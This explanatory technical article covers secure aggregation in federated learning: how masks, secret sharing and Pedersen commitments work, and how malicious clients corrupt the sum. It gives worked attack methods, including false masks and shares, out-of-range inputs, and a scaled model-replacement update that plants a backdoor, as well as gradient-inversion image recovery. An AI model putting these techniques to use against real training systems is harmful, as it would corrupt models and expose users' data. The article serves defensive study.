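# Malicious participants in secure aggregation: how inconsistent inputs corrupt training and how commitments detect them

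## What is secure aggregation, and what does it leave unchecked?

Secure aggregation is a kind of cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many clients' vectors and nothing else about them. The clients are usually phones, the vectors are long lists of numbers, and the sum is usually used to train a machine learning model. Because the server cannot see any single vector, it cannot easily tell when one is wrong. The protocol hides the vector of someone who controls a client and wants to corrupt the sum, just as it hides the vectors of honest participants.

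### Why hide a single update?

Federated learning trains a model on data that stay on their owners' devices. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result, usually as an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received, with one number per parameter. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more training examples, adds the average to the current model, and starts the next round.

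The raw data never leave the phone, but the update does, and it leaks information about the data. McMahan and colleagues noted the simplest case, in which a model takes as input a tally of the words in a text. The non-zero entries of a client's gradient (the direction in which its data push the model) then reveal exactly which words the phone's owner typed.

A bare update is hard to treat as anonymous, because a server can also recover training images from it. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) build on a known method. If only one image in a batch activates a given unit in the network's first layer, dividing one part of that unit's gradient by another gives back the image exactly. Their attack recovers such images and subtracts their contribution from the gradient. Some units are then left with only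 one remaining image that activates them, so the attack can recover those images too, and it repeats the process. A server that doesn't tamper with the model can recover 94 to 100 percent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with their labels. This result applies when clients send one plain gradient per round and the network has a fully connected first layer, so it does not carry over to every deployment.

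The server doesn't need to see individual updates, because federated averaging uses only their weighted average, which can be computed from sums. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and appends that number as an extra entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

### How masks hide a vector

Most of today's protocols descend from the one in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). The idea of hiding inputs behind masks that cancel was older, and the paper credits a quite similar protocol by Ács and Castelluccia. Bonawitz and colleagues made the approach work for phones, which have little bandwidth and can drop out without notice.

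Before masking, each client rounds its update to whole numbers. All later arithmetic is modulo a fixed number R, so only the remainder after division by R is kept, and totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rounding barely reduces model quality when R is large, say 2^32 or more. Because totals wrap round, adding a random number between 0 and R − 1 to an input makes every result equally likely, whatever the input was, so the masked number on its own reveals nothing about the input.

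The masks must cancel in the sum, so clients have to agree on them in pairs. Phones can communicate only through the server, so they use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to establish a secret without revealing it to the server. One client picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, computed in a mathematical group where it is infeasible to recover a from g^a. Another client picks a secret number b and publishes g^b. The first raises g^b to the power a, the second raises g^a to the power b, and both get g^(ab). The server has only g^a and g^b and cannot compute g^(ab) from them. The two clients hash g^(ab) to get their pairwise seed, a short shared secret.

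Each of the two then feeds the seed into a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long run of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same run, so both clients now hold an identical mask as long as the update, and neither had to send it. The client with the lower number adds the mask to its vector and the client with the higher number subtracts it. (Some papers swap the signs. Nothing depends on it.)

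A client does this with every partner. The signed sum of its masks is its client key. The client adds this key to its input and sends the result, called its masked vector, to the server.

### An example with three clients

Suppose three clients hold single-entry vectors with the values 1, 2 and 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask s12 = 4, clients 1 and 3 share s13 = 8, and clients 2 and 3 share s23 = 5.

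| Client | Input | Pairwise masks | Client key (mod 11) | Masked value (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + 4 + 8 = 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | − 4 + 5 = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | − 8 − 5 = −13 | 9 | 1 |

The server receives 2, 3 and 1 and adds them to get 6, which is the true sum of the inputs. The client keys add up to 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, so they cancel in the total.

The server can infer nothing about client 1 from the masked value 2 except what follows from the sum. If the inputs had been 3, 3 and 0 and the masks s12 = 0, s13 = 10 and s23 = 0, the masked values would still have been 2, 3 and 1. For every triple of inputs that adds up to 6, exactly eleven choices of masks produce the values the server saw, so this evidence doesn't make any of these triples more likely than another.

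The modulus must be larger than the largest total that honest inputs can produce, or the total could wrap around. If each of three inputs lies between 0 and 3, the total is at most 9, so a modulus of 11 is large enough.

### When a phone drops out

If client 3 loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their seeds but before it sends anything, the server has only the masked values 2 and 3. These add up to 5, but the inputs of clients 1 and 2 add up to 3. The extra 2 comes from the masks that client 3 should have cancelled, which add up to 8 + 5 = 13, or 2 modulo 11.

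The server could ask the remaining clients for the seeds they shared with client 3, but some of them might drop out before answering, which would leave new masks uncancelled and require another round of requests. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this problem with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that enough pieces rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. The standard scheme, due to Shamir, hides the secret in a polynomial. To share the secret 7 among three clients so that any two can rebuild it, its owner picks a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, for instance 7 + 3x, and hands out the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. For a higher threshold t, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

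At the start of the round, every client splits its private Diffie–Hellman key in this way and sends one encrypted share to each of the other clients. If a client later drops out, t of the remaining clients send their shares of its key to the server, which rebuilds the key. The server then uses the key to derive the seeds that the missing client had in common with the others, and removes the leftover masks.

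This repair creates a new weakness. If client 3 was only slow, its masked value of 1 may arrive after the server has learned that s13 = 8 and s23 = 5. The server can then compute 1 + 8 + 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and so recover client 3's input. A dishonest server could do this without waiting for a slow client by falsely claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

The remedy is a self mask. Each client picks one more random seed that it has in common with nobody, expands it, adds the result to its vector, and secret-shares this seed as well. Written out, with PRG for the generator, b_i for the self seed and s_ij for the pairwise seeds, client i sends

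y_i = x_i + PRG(b_i) + Σ_{j>i} PRG(s_ij) − Σ_{j<i} PRG(s_ij) (mod R).

At the end of the round, the server requests shares of each client's private key if the client dropped out, or shares of its self seed if its masked vector arrived. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client, so one mask always remains on a vector that should stay hidden. The self masks make the client keys add up to the total of the self masks instead of zero, so the server rebuilds that total and subtracts it.

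Secure aggregation adds modest overhead for clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries each, a client's traffic is 1.73 times the size of the bare update. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, because each entry needs 26 bits to keep the sum of 1,024 entries from wrapping around. The server does more work, especially when clients drop out, because it has to regenerate every mask between a missing client and each remaining one. In the 2017 prototype, with 500 clients and 100,000 entries each, the server's computing time rose from 2 seconds without dropouts to 62 seconds when a tenth of the clients dropped out.

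### Fewer neighbours, real phones

A thousand clients make almost half a million pairs. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduce this number by having each client share masks with only a few others, its neighbours in a sparse graph. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If the graph split into disconnected clusters, the masks would cancel within each cluster and the server could learn each cluster's sum. A client whose neighbours all colluded with the server would have no protection, since they would know its pairwise masks and hold the shares of its self seed. Bell and colleagues calculate that, among 10,000 clients, having 3 percent of the others as neighbours is enough to ensure that each client's input is summed with at least 5,000 others, even if 5 percent of the clients are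 corrupt and another 5 percent drop out.

Researchers call the two protocols SecAgg and SecAgg+, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) treats the 2017 masking scheme as the basic structure of many later protocols. Google has deployed both SecAgg and SecAgg+. According to its white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the company's phone keyboard trains on hundreds to thousands of devices per round, and the sparse-graph protocol made secure aggregation efficient enough for several of its models, including a next-word predictor for US English launched in June 2023. Gascón and Raykova acknowledge in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that the need for phones to stay online through several exchanges has held back wider use. They describe Google's newest protocol, which requires a single message from each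 phone and runs the server's part inside secure hardware.

### What the security proof covers

The Gboard paper assumes a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Bonawitz and colleagues also prove a version secure against malicious parties, who may depart from the protocol in any way and pool what they know. A malicious server could tell some clients that client 3 had survived and others that it had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the clients sign the list of survivors and continue only if they see t signatures on the same list. Only a malicious client would sign two different lists, so if m of the n clients are malicious, two conflicting lists can gather at most n + m signatures in total. Any t above half of n + m therefore prevents the attack. With t just above two thirds of n, the protocol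 withstands a malicious server colluding with almost a third of the clients.

The proof establishes that honest clients' inputs stay private: whatever the attackers do, they learn no more than the sum of the inputs from a large group of honest clients. The group has to be large because no masking scheme can prevent attackers from subtracting their own inputs from a total. If clients 2 and 3 in the example report their inputs to the server, it can compute 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, which is client 1's input.

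The proof limits what attackers can learn, but does not establish that the sum is correct. It shows that someone who knew only the honest clients' sum could have made up everything the attackers saw, regardless of what the attackers put into the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it is "much harder to additionally guarantee correctness and availability". The theorem still holds if a client submits a number outside the permitted range, masks its vector with the wrong key or hands out inconsistent shares.

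As a stopgap, they let the server discard an obviously absurd result and repeat the round with other clients. They conceded that a client that merely doubled its real values would be hard to notice. They also considered zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that its hidden input is in range without revealing anything else about it. But they found that, with the techniques they knew, even one such proof would require more resources than the entire protocol.

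Other secure aggregation protocols share this gap with the 2017 protocol. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which uses secure aggregation to answer statistical queries, notes that single-server protocols typically ensure confidentiality but not correctness when an adversary is malicious. In that system, clients are supposed to add random noise to their inputs, but a corrupt client can leave the noise out or compute its input wrongly. The answer is then wrong, although the honest inputs are as safe as before. Screening the devices does not help much either. Google's keyboard service tries to keep botnets out by checking a token that certifies a phone's integrity, but this does not check the numbers the phone then sends.

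### Privacy, detection and robustness

In papers, "malicious security" can mean any of three different properties. To tell them apart, we assume that client 3 in the example is malicious and that permitted inputs run from 0 to 3. The honest inputs are 1 and 2, as before.

Privacy means that nobody learns anything about the honest inputs except that they add up to 3. It can hold even when the server ends up with a meaningless result. A server could also block bad inputs without providing any privacy, by collecting every input unmasked and discarding any above 3.

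Detection means that the server finds out when someone has cheated, though not necessarily who, and abandons the round. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol of this type, ACORN-detect, built on the sparse-graph design. Detection keeps a corrupted sum out of the model, but it also lets any malicious client stop every round it joins by cheating. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a relatively weak guarantee", which seems fair for training runs that need many rounds in a row.

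Robustness means that an honest server always obtains a sum, whatever a limited number of malicious clients do. Dropout resilience, as Ma and colleagues define it, is a weaker property that guarantees a sum when some clients disappear, but only if every client follows the protocol until then. The 2017 protocol already had dropout resilience. ACORN-robust, the second protocol of Bell and colleagues, achieves robustness by identifying the cheating clients and removing their contributions from the sum.

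Formally, the output of a robust protocol must equal the sum of the honest clients' inputs plus some input for each malicious client. In the example, this rules out no output if client 3 may choose any number from 0 to 10, because 3 plus its choice can be any remainder modulo 11. The definition restricts the output only when the inputs are limited, and Ma and colleagues call the version with a limit disruption resistance. If inputs must be from 0 to 3, the server must end up with 3, 4, 5 or 6, though client 3 can still lie about which of the four permitted inputs is its own.

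## How can one client corrupt the sum without being seen?

The basic masking protocol doesn't force client 3 to use an input between 0 and 3. The server adds whatever number modulo 11 the client sends. Suppose client 3 agrees with client 2 on the mask s23 = 5, as before, but then subtracts 2 instead of 5. Its client key becomes −8 − 2 = −10, which is 1 modulo 11, so it sends 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 1. The server adds 2, 3 and 4 and gets 9, but the true sum is 6.

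Client 3 could also leave its masks alone and pretend that its input is 6.

| What client 3 does | Input | Client key (mod 11) | Masked value (mod 11) | Sum at the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 3 | − 8 − 5 = 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Subtracts 2 instead of 5 | 3 | − 8 − 2 = 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Uses an input of 6 | 6 | − 8 − 5 = 9 | 4 | 9 |

Both ways of cheating produce the same message, a 4. The server never sees the input and the key separately, so it cannot tell which was wrong. It cannot even tell that something was wrong, because an honest round could have produced the same messages. For example, if all three clients had the input 3 and the masks were s12 = 0, s13 = 10 and s23 = 0, the masked values would also be 2, 3 and 4.

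The total doesn't help the server much in detecting cheating either. Three honest inputs cannot add up to more than 9, so a total of 10 would prove that someone had cheated, but every other remainder modulo 11 is a possible honest total. Bonawitz and colleagues use the smallest modulus that can hold every honest total, which is n(R_U − 1) + 1 for n clients with inputs from 0 to R_U − 1. In the example this would be 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and honest clients could then have produced any total the server might get.

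### Every false message becomes an offset

After adding up the masked vectors, the server subtracts the total of the client keys, which it rebuilds from shares. A malicious client can interfere at both steps. It can send a masked vector that is off by some vector d, and it can make the server rebuild a key total that is off by some vector e. If x_i are the correct inputs, y_i the masked vectors that arrive and K the correct total of the client keys, the server computes

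z = Σ y_i − (K + e) = Σ x_i + d − e (mod R).

The result is the true sum plus an offset, d − e. This covers every vector a client could send, since any vector differs from the correct one by some d.

The simplest case is an input outside the permitted range. When client 3 uses 6 instead of 3, d is 3 and e is 0. Su, Bangalore and colleagues, whose *SCIF* protocol splits each input among several servers, call this a simple attack that can completely invalidate the result. The client doesn't tamper with the cryptography and follows every other instruction.

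A client can also send a vector other than its input plus its client key, such as zeros, random numbers or last round's message. If client 3 sends 0, the server gets 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, an offset of −1. With real vectors, a message of zeros leaves the masks of all the sender's neighbours uncancelled, so the offset looks like random noise.

If a client expands a different pairwise seed than its neighbour does, d is the difference between the two resulting masks. Client 3 using 2 instead of 5 is a one-entry example. A pseudorandom generator's outputs for two different seeds look unrelated, even if the seeds differ in a single bit, so every entry of a real update shifts by a different random-looking amount. Client 2 does not notice, because it added the right mask and never learns what client 3 subtracted.

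If clients 2 and 3 are both malicious and both use 2 instead of 5, the masks still cancel and the sum is correct. The result is correct as long as the client keys add up to the total the server subtracts, no matter how each client arrived at its key. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), a secure aggregation system that checks clients' inputs, builds on this observation.

### False shares

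A client can also offset the sum through the shares it hands out at the start of a round. It masks its vector with one self seed but splits a different one among the other clients. The server later rebuilds the second seed, expands it into a mask and subtracts that mask, so the difference between the two masks stays in the sum.

A client can corrupt the sum without sending a vector. Suppose client 3 splits a false private key among the others and then drops out on purpose. The server should subtract the leftover masks 8 and 5 from the total of 5, which would give 3 modulo 11. The false key gives it other masks, say 6 and 3, so it computes 5 − 9 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The server could detect the false key by raising g to the power of the rebuilt key and comparing the result with client 3's public key, but it would still lack the right masks. The 2017 protocol does not include this check, and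 it has no public value to compare with the self seed.

The clients who hold the shares can also lie. The line 7 + 3x split the secret 7 into the shares 10, 2 and 5, any two of which recover it. If the third holder reports 6 instead of 5, the server gets 7 from the first two shares, 1 from the first and third, and 5 from the second and third. A server that uses only two shares may subtract the wrong mask without detecting the error. A server that compares all three finds that they don't fit one line, but it can't tell which share is false, or whether the holder lied or the secret's owner gave the holder a 6.

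With enough extra shares, the server can correct some false ones. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a system in which clients check one another's inputs, uses the fact that Shamir shares form an error-correcting code. If t of n shares are enough to rebuild the secret, the server can recover it despite q false shares and m missing ones as long as 2q + m is less than n − t + 1. In the example this allows no false shares, but a fourth holder would allow one. With 1,000 holders and a threshold of 667, the server could correct up to 166 false shares if none were missing. However, this recovers only the secret that the owner split, so if the owner split a false secret consistently, the server would find no errors to correct.

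### Different values for different receivers

A client that sends inconsistent values to its receivers can do damage even when the receivers recognise a false value. Ma and colleagues show this with an example from Armadillo, which hides vectors with encryption instead of pairwise masks. Each client encrypts its vector under a short key and splits the key among a small committee of clients called decryptors. Each decryptor adds up the shares it holds, and the server rebuilds the sum of the keys from these totals.

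Suppose three clients have the keys 1, 2 and 3, and any two decryptors can rebuild the sum. The first decryptor should hold the shares 2, 4 and 2, and the second should hold 3, 6 and 1 (the values of the lines 1 + x, 2 + 2x and 3 − x at x = 1 and x = 2). Client 3 sends a valid share to the first decryptor but an invalid one to the second, which detects it and leaves client 3 out. The decryptors' totals are then 8 and 9, from which the server rebuilds 7. The correct sum is 6 with client 3 and 3 without it, and no group of clients has keys that add up to 7. The decryptors must agree on whose shares to add for the result to be meaningful.

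The same problem arises with several servers. In SCIF, each client splits its input into random pieces that add up to the input and sends each piece to several servers, so a malicious client could send two servers different versions of the same piece. Servers can detect this by comparing hashes of the pieces they both hold. Su and colleagues also require each client to prove to every server that its shares belong to one valid input.

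Some misconduct disrupts the round without shifting the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a client can send other clients malformed messages, which make them abort. If enough clients abort, the round fails visibly because the server gets no sum.

### When the cheater controls the offset

A client knows the offset if it knows both the correct value and the value it used. It knows both for its own input, client key and self seed, and it can compute the correct pairwise masks before replacing them. Client 3 knows that using 2 instead of 5 raises the sum by 3. It does not know that the sum is now 9, because it does not know the other inputs.

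A client can choose the offset more easily through its masked vector than through its seeds. One short seed determines every entry of a mask, and the client has no practical way to find a seed that produces a particular vector with a million entries. It can instead compute its masked vector correctly and then add the offset d that it wants. If it has also used false seeds, it can work out their effect in advance and subtract it.

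Some cheating clients can only add noise to the sum, because they cannot predict how their cheating will change it. A client that misreports its share of an honest client's self seed knows neither the true seed nor the false one that the server will rebuild. A client that splits its own secret into shares that do not all lie on one polynomial knows which secrets the server might rebuild, but not which shares the server will use, because that may depend on who stays online.

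### Why the honest inputs stay hidden

Client 3's false mask doesn't help client 3 or the server learn an honest input. It changes only the message client 3 sends. Clients 1 and 2 still send the messages 2 and 3, and they still share the mask s12 = 4, which client 3 doesn't know.

If client 3 gives the server all its secrets, the server can subtract s13 = 8 from client 1's message and s23 = 5 from client 2's, which leaves 2 − 8 = 5 and 3 − 5 = 9 modulo 11. Only s12 still masks the two inputs. The results add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11, so the server learns that the honest inputs total 3. It would have learned the same total if client 3 had been honest and given it the same secrets. The server cannot tell whether the inputs are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, because exactly one value of s12 fits each pair.

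Bonawitz and colleagues prove that malicious clients acting without the server's help learn nothing about the other clients' inputs from the protocol's messages. This holds whatever the malicious clients send and whatever the threshold for rebuilding secrets.

The masks also protect a cheater. An input of 6 plus a random key is just as random as an input of 3 plus a random key, so the server cannot screen masked vectors for unusual length, large entries or strange patterns, as it might with unmasked updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) conclude in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that under secure aggregation the server cannot detect that a malicious model went into the sum or who submitted it. This holds for the basic protocol, in which clients send nothing that the server could check their vectors against.

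### Why a limit on inputs is not enough

Requiring each client to prove that its input is within the permitted range would not guarantee a correct sum. Client 3 can truthfully prove that its input is 3 and then send 4, using the false key 1. The proof is valid, but no check links the proven input to the message, or client 3's key to the other clients' keys. Lycklama and colleagues therefore argue that the server must establish that the aggregation is correct before limits on inputs can be effective.

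Bell and colleagues set three conditions for ACORN. Each masked vector must equal the client's input plus its key, each input must be within bounds so that nothing wraps around, and the clients' keys must add up to the total that the server subtracts. A client can prove the first two conditions by itself, but the third depends on every client's key. Each client could instead prove that it generated its key as instructed, but it would have to prove every key agreement and every run of the generator. Both teams reject this because it would take too much computation.

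### What noise does to a model

The damage to a model depends on whether the offset is random or chosen. Suppose 100 clients each send an update with entries between −1 and 1, encoded as 16-bit whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. The largest total that honest clients can produce for an entry is 100 × 65,535 = 6,553,500, so the modulus must be at least 6,553,501.

If one client uses a wrong mask, each entry of the total shifts by an amount that looks uniformly random. Every remainder from 0 to 6,553,500 is then equally likely, whatever the honest clients sent. After the server converts the total back and divides by 100, each entry of the average is a random number between −1 and 1. If a useful update would have moved a parameter by a few thousandths, the noise is far larger than the update. The other 99 clients' work is lost because the random shift hides their sum in the same way that a mask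 hides an input.

Such noise is easy to notice. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* uses the modulus 2^32, about 4.3 billion. With the same 100 clients and 16-bit entries, a wrong mask would push more than 99.8 percent of the entries above any total that honest clients could reach. With the smaller modulus, honest clients could reach any entry's value, but the server can still see that the new model no longer works. Either way, the server can discard the result, but it doesn't know whom to exclude from the next round.

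### How a chosen offset replaces the model

An attacker can choose an offset that leaves the server with a plausible model of the attacker's own design. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Their attacker first trains a model X that does the intended job well but also contains a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only on certain inputs. For example, X might classify pictures correctly except that it labels green cars as birds. The attacker wants the server's averaging to turn the current model G into X.

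With 100 clients and equal weights, the new model is

G_new = G + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_100) / 100,

where u_i is client i's update. If the attacker is client 100, it can set G_new equal to X and solve for its own update:

u_100 = 100 (X − G) − (u_1 + … + u_99).

The masks hide the honest updates from the attacker too. But once the model is close to its final form, honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero and send 100 (X − G).

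For example, one parameter might be 0.50 in G and 0.80 in X, and the 99 honest updates to it might add up to 0.40. If the attacker sends the plain difference of 0.30, the new value is 0.50 + (0.40 + 0.30)/100 = 0.507, and the backdoor nearly disappears in the average. If it sends 100 × 0.30 = 30, the new value is 0.50 + (0.40 + 30)/100 = 0.804, which differs from the attacker's target by only the 0.004 that the honest clients contributed. In the 16-bit encoding, the attacker's entry is about 1.02 million, well above the permitted maximum of 65,535, but once masked it looks as random as any other entry.

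The factor of 100 is the number by which the server divides the sum, which need not be the number of clients in the round. In the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 10 of 100 participants took part in each round, but the server divided by 100 to move the model more slowly, so the attacker scaled its update by 100. An attacker who does not know the divisor can raise the factor from round to round and test how well the backdoor works. A factor that is too small still has an effect. At 50, the parameter in the example would move about halfway, to 0.654.

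Several malicious clients in one round can split the scaled update among themselves, because their offsets add up. Ten of them would each have to send only 10 (X − G). But in experiments by Bagdasaryan's team and by Lycklama and colleagues, a single client was enough when update size was not limited.

### Wrap-around

The modulus barely limits this attack. It must be large enough to hold the sum of 100 full-sized updates, and one client can use that whole range. In the encoding above, the total can represent any number from −100 to 100. The attacker's 100 (X − G) fits as long as each entry of X − G lies between −1 and 1 and adding the honest updates doesn't push the total out of range.

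If the total does go past the end of the range, it wraps round, so a total of 120 would come out as about −80 and move the parameter in the wrong direction. An attacker therefore has to keep the final total within range to produce a particular model, but not to cause damage.

Wrap-around also lets a client subtract from the sum, even though no input can be negative. Suppose client 3 in the small example uses the input 9 with its correct key. Adding 9 modulo 11 is the same as subtracting 2. The sum is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, or 1 modulo 11, which is less than the 3 that the honest clients contributed.

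### One entry can be enough

An attacker can corrupt the model by changing only one entry in the vector. An image classifier usually computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Its last layer typically adds one adjustable constant to each score. If the constant for "bird" is large enough, the model labels every picture a bird, even though its millions of other parameters are intact.

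The example count that each client appends to its update is also vulnerable. If 100 clients have 100 examples each, the server should divide the weighted sum by 10,000. A client that shifts its count by −9,000 makes the server divide by 1,000 instead, so the model moves ten times as far as it should. A total of 1,000 is not suspicious in itself, because 100 clients with 10 examples each would produce the same total.

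A single false entry can be enough to corrupt an aggregate statistic. Bell and colleagues consider counts in which each of 10,000 devices may add 1 to a category. A device that adds 5,000 instead can make it look as if half the devices chose a category that nobody chose.

Spot checks are a poor defence against a client that changes only a few entries. A server that checked 1,000 random entries of a million-entry vector would almost certainly find an out-of-range entry if 1 percent of them were out of range, but it would miss a single bad entry 999 times in 1,000. Bell and colleagues make this objection to zPROBE, which checks a random subset of entries to reduce overhead. They say it stops clients from corrupting a sizeable fraction of a vector, but a few large changes can be enough to corrupt a model.

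## How does a Pedersen commitment work, and what does it rest on?

In the basic protocol, client 3 can send any number because the server has nothing to compare it with. To give the server a basis for comparison, the client first sends a commitment, a short value computed from its secret number and a random blinding value. The client can later open the commitment by revealing the number and the blinding value, and anyone can then recompute the commitment and check that it matches. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the number, and binding, meaning that the client cannot open it to a different number.

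Opening a client's commitment would expose its input, so secure aggregation needs commitments that the server can combine without opening them, so that only the total has to be revealed. RoFL, ACORN and the design in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) all build on a formula that Pedersen (1992) used in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* to check the shares of a secret. Pedersen presented it as closely related to an earlier scheme, which differed only in how its two public numbers were chosen.

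### The formula in a toy group

The formula needs a group like the ones used for Diffie–Hellman key agreement, with a prime number q of elements, all of them powers of one element g. It also needs a second element h, and nobody may know the exponent x for which g^x = h. To commit to a value v, the client picks a random blinding value r between 0 and q − 1 and computes

C = g^v h^r.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group small enough to work with by hand. They repeat after 11 different values, so exponents are reduced modulo 11, like the masks in the three-client example. This example uses g = 2 and h = 3.

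| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

A client that commits to 3 with blinding factor 5 computes 8 × 13 = 104, which is 12 modulo 23. Another client commits to 4 with blinding factor 2 and gets 16 × 9 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23.

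The server can multiply these two commitments without opening either. Exponents add when powers are multiplied, so

g^v₁ h^r₁ × g^v₂ h^r₂ = g^(v₁+v₂) h^(r₁+r₂),

which is a commitment to the sum of the values, blinded by the sum of the blinding values. Here the product is 12 × 6 = 72, or 3 modulo 23. A commitment to 7 with blinding 7 is 13 × 2 = 26, which is also 3. If the clients reveal only the totals 7 and 7, the server can check the sum and still doesn't know who committed to what. Raising a commitment to a power multiplies its content in the same way: 12² is 6 modulo 23, which commits to 6 with blinding 10.

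The sum wraps around at q because the exponents do. A protocol that used different moduli for masks and commitments would have to account for two kinds of wrap-around. Bell and colleagues avoid this in ACORN by setting the modulus of the masks to the order of the group, which is above 2^250. They pack several entries of the vector into each masked number so that space isn't wasted.

### Why it hides

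Suppose the server sees the commitment 12 and has unlimited time to try every opening. It finds these:

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding that gives 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Every value appears once. This holds in general because every element of the group is h^r for exactly one r. For any v, C divided by g^v is an element of the group, so exactly one blinding value fits. The client picked its blinding value at random, so all eleven commitments were equally likely for every v, and the server learns nothing about v from seeing one of them. The masks hide an input for the same reason, except that real masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so enough computing could in principle break them. No amount of computing can recover v from the commitment alone, so cryptographers call the hiding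 perfect.

Hiding depends on using a fresh blinding value for each commitment. If a client committed to 3 and to 4 with the same blinding value 5, the commitments would be 12 and 1. Dividing 1 by 12 modulo 23 gives 2, which is g^1, so anyone could see that the committed values differ by 1.

### Why it binds

The table of openings shows that the commitment 12 can be opened to any value. The client is bound to its original value only because it can't find the other openings.

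Suppose a client does find two openings of the same commitment, v with r and v′ with r′, where v and v′ differ. Then g^v h^r = g^v′ h^r′, and moving the terms around gives g^(v−v′) = h^(r′−r). The two blinding values must differ as well, since otherwise the right side would be 1 and the values would be equal. Writing h as g^x turns this into v − v′ = x(r′ − r) modulo q. Because q is prime, the client can divide:

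x = (v − v′) / (r′ − r) (mod q).

So anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can compute the exponent x that nobody was supposed to know. Finding such an exponent from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem. The discrete logarithm assumption, which nobody has proved, is that no feasible computation solves this problem in a well-chosen large group.

In the toy group the problem is easy, since the table of powers shows that 3 = 2^8. Someone who knows this exponent can write the commitment 12 as a power of 2 alone, 2^(3 + 8×5) = 2^43, which equals 2^10 in this group. To open it to 4, they solve 4 + 8r′ = 10 modulo 11 and get r′ = 9. The check succeeds because 2^4 × 3^9 = 16 × 18 = 288, which is 12 modulo 23. Conversely, anyone who has both openings can recover the exponent by computing (3 − 4) / (9 − 5) = −1/4, which is 8 modulo 11.

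Real systems use groups too large for anyone to write out the table. RoFL and ACORN both use Curve25519, a common elliptic curve. Lycklama and colleagues put its security at 126 bits, meaning the best attack they allow for takes about 2^126 steps.

### Choosing h so that nobody knows the exponent

A client that chose h could pick the exponent 8, publish h = 2^8 = 3 and then open its commitments to any value. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants do it together by flipping coins. In a simple version of the joint method, each participant picks a random group element and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are published, everyone reveals their element, and h is the product of these elements. Without the hashes, the last participant could wait to see the others' elements and then choose one that makes the product a power of g whose exponent it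 knows.

Designers today commonly choose h without a meeting. They hash a public phrase to get a number, then turn that number into a group element without choosing an exponent. Modulo 23, squaring the number is enough, because the square of any non-zero number is a power of 2. If the hash gives 7, then h = 7^2 = 49, which is 3 modulo 23. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and it doesn't reveal that 3 is 2^8.

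Knowing the exponent x doesn't help anyone learn the committed value, because the hiding argument doesn't depend on x. A server could therefore choose h without endangering the clients' inputs, as long as h is in the group and isn't 1. The clients should check both conditions. Pedersen's test for membership is easy, since an element belongs to the group exactly when its q-th power is 1. If the server chose h = 22, which fails the test, every power of h would be 1 or 22. A commitment to 3 would then be 8 or 15, whatever the blinding, and the server could work out the value.

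### One commitment for a whole vector

A model update has perhaps a million entries. Committing to each one separately works, but Bell and colleagues calculate that for 2^20 entries the commitments alone would take over 33 megabytes. The vector form uses a separate public element for each entry and a single blinding value:

C = h^r × g₁^v₁ × g₂^v₂ × … × g_ℓ^v_ℓ.

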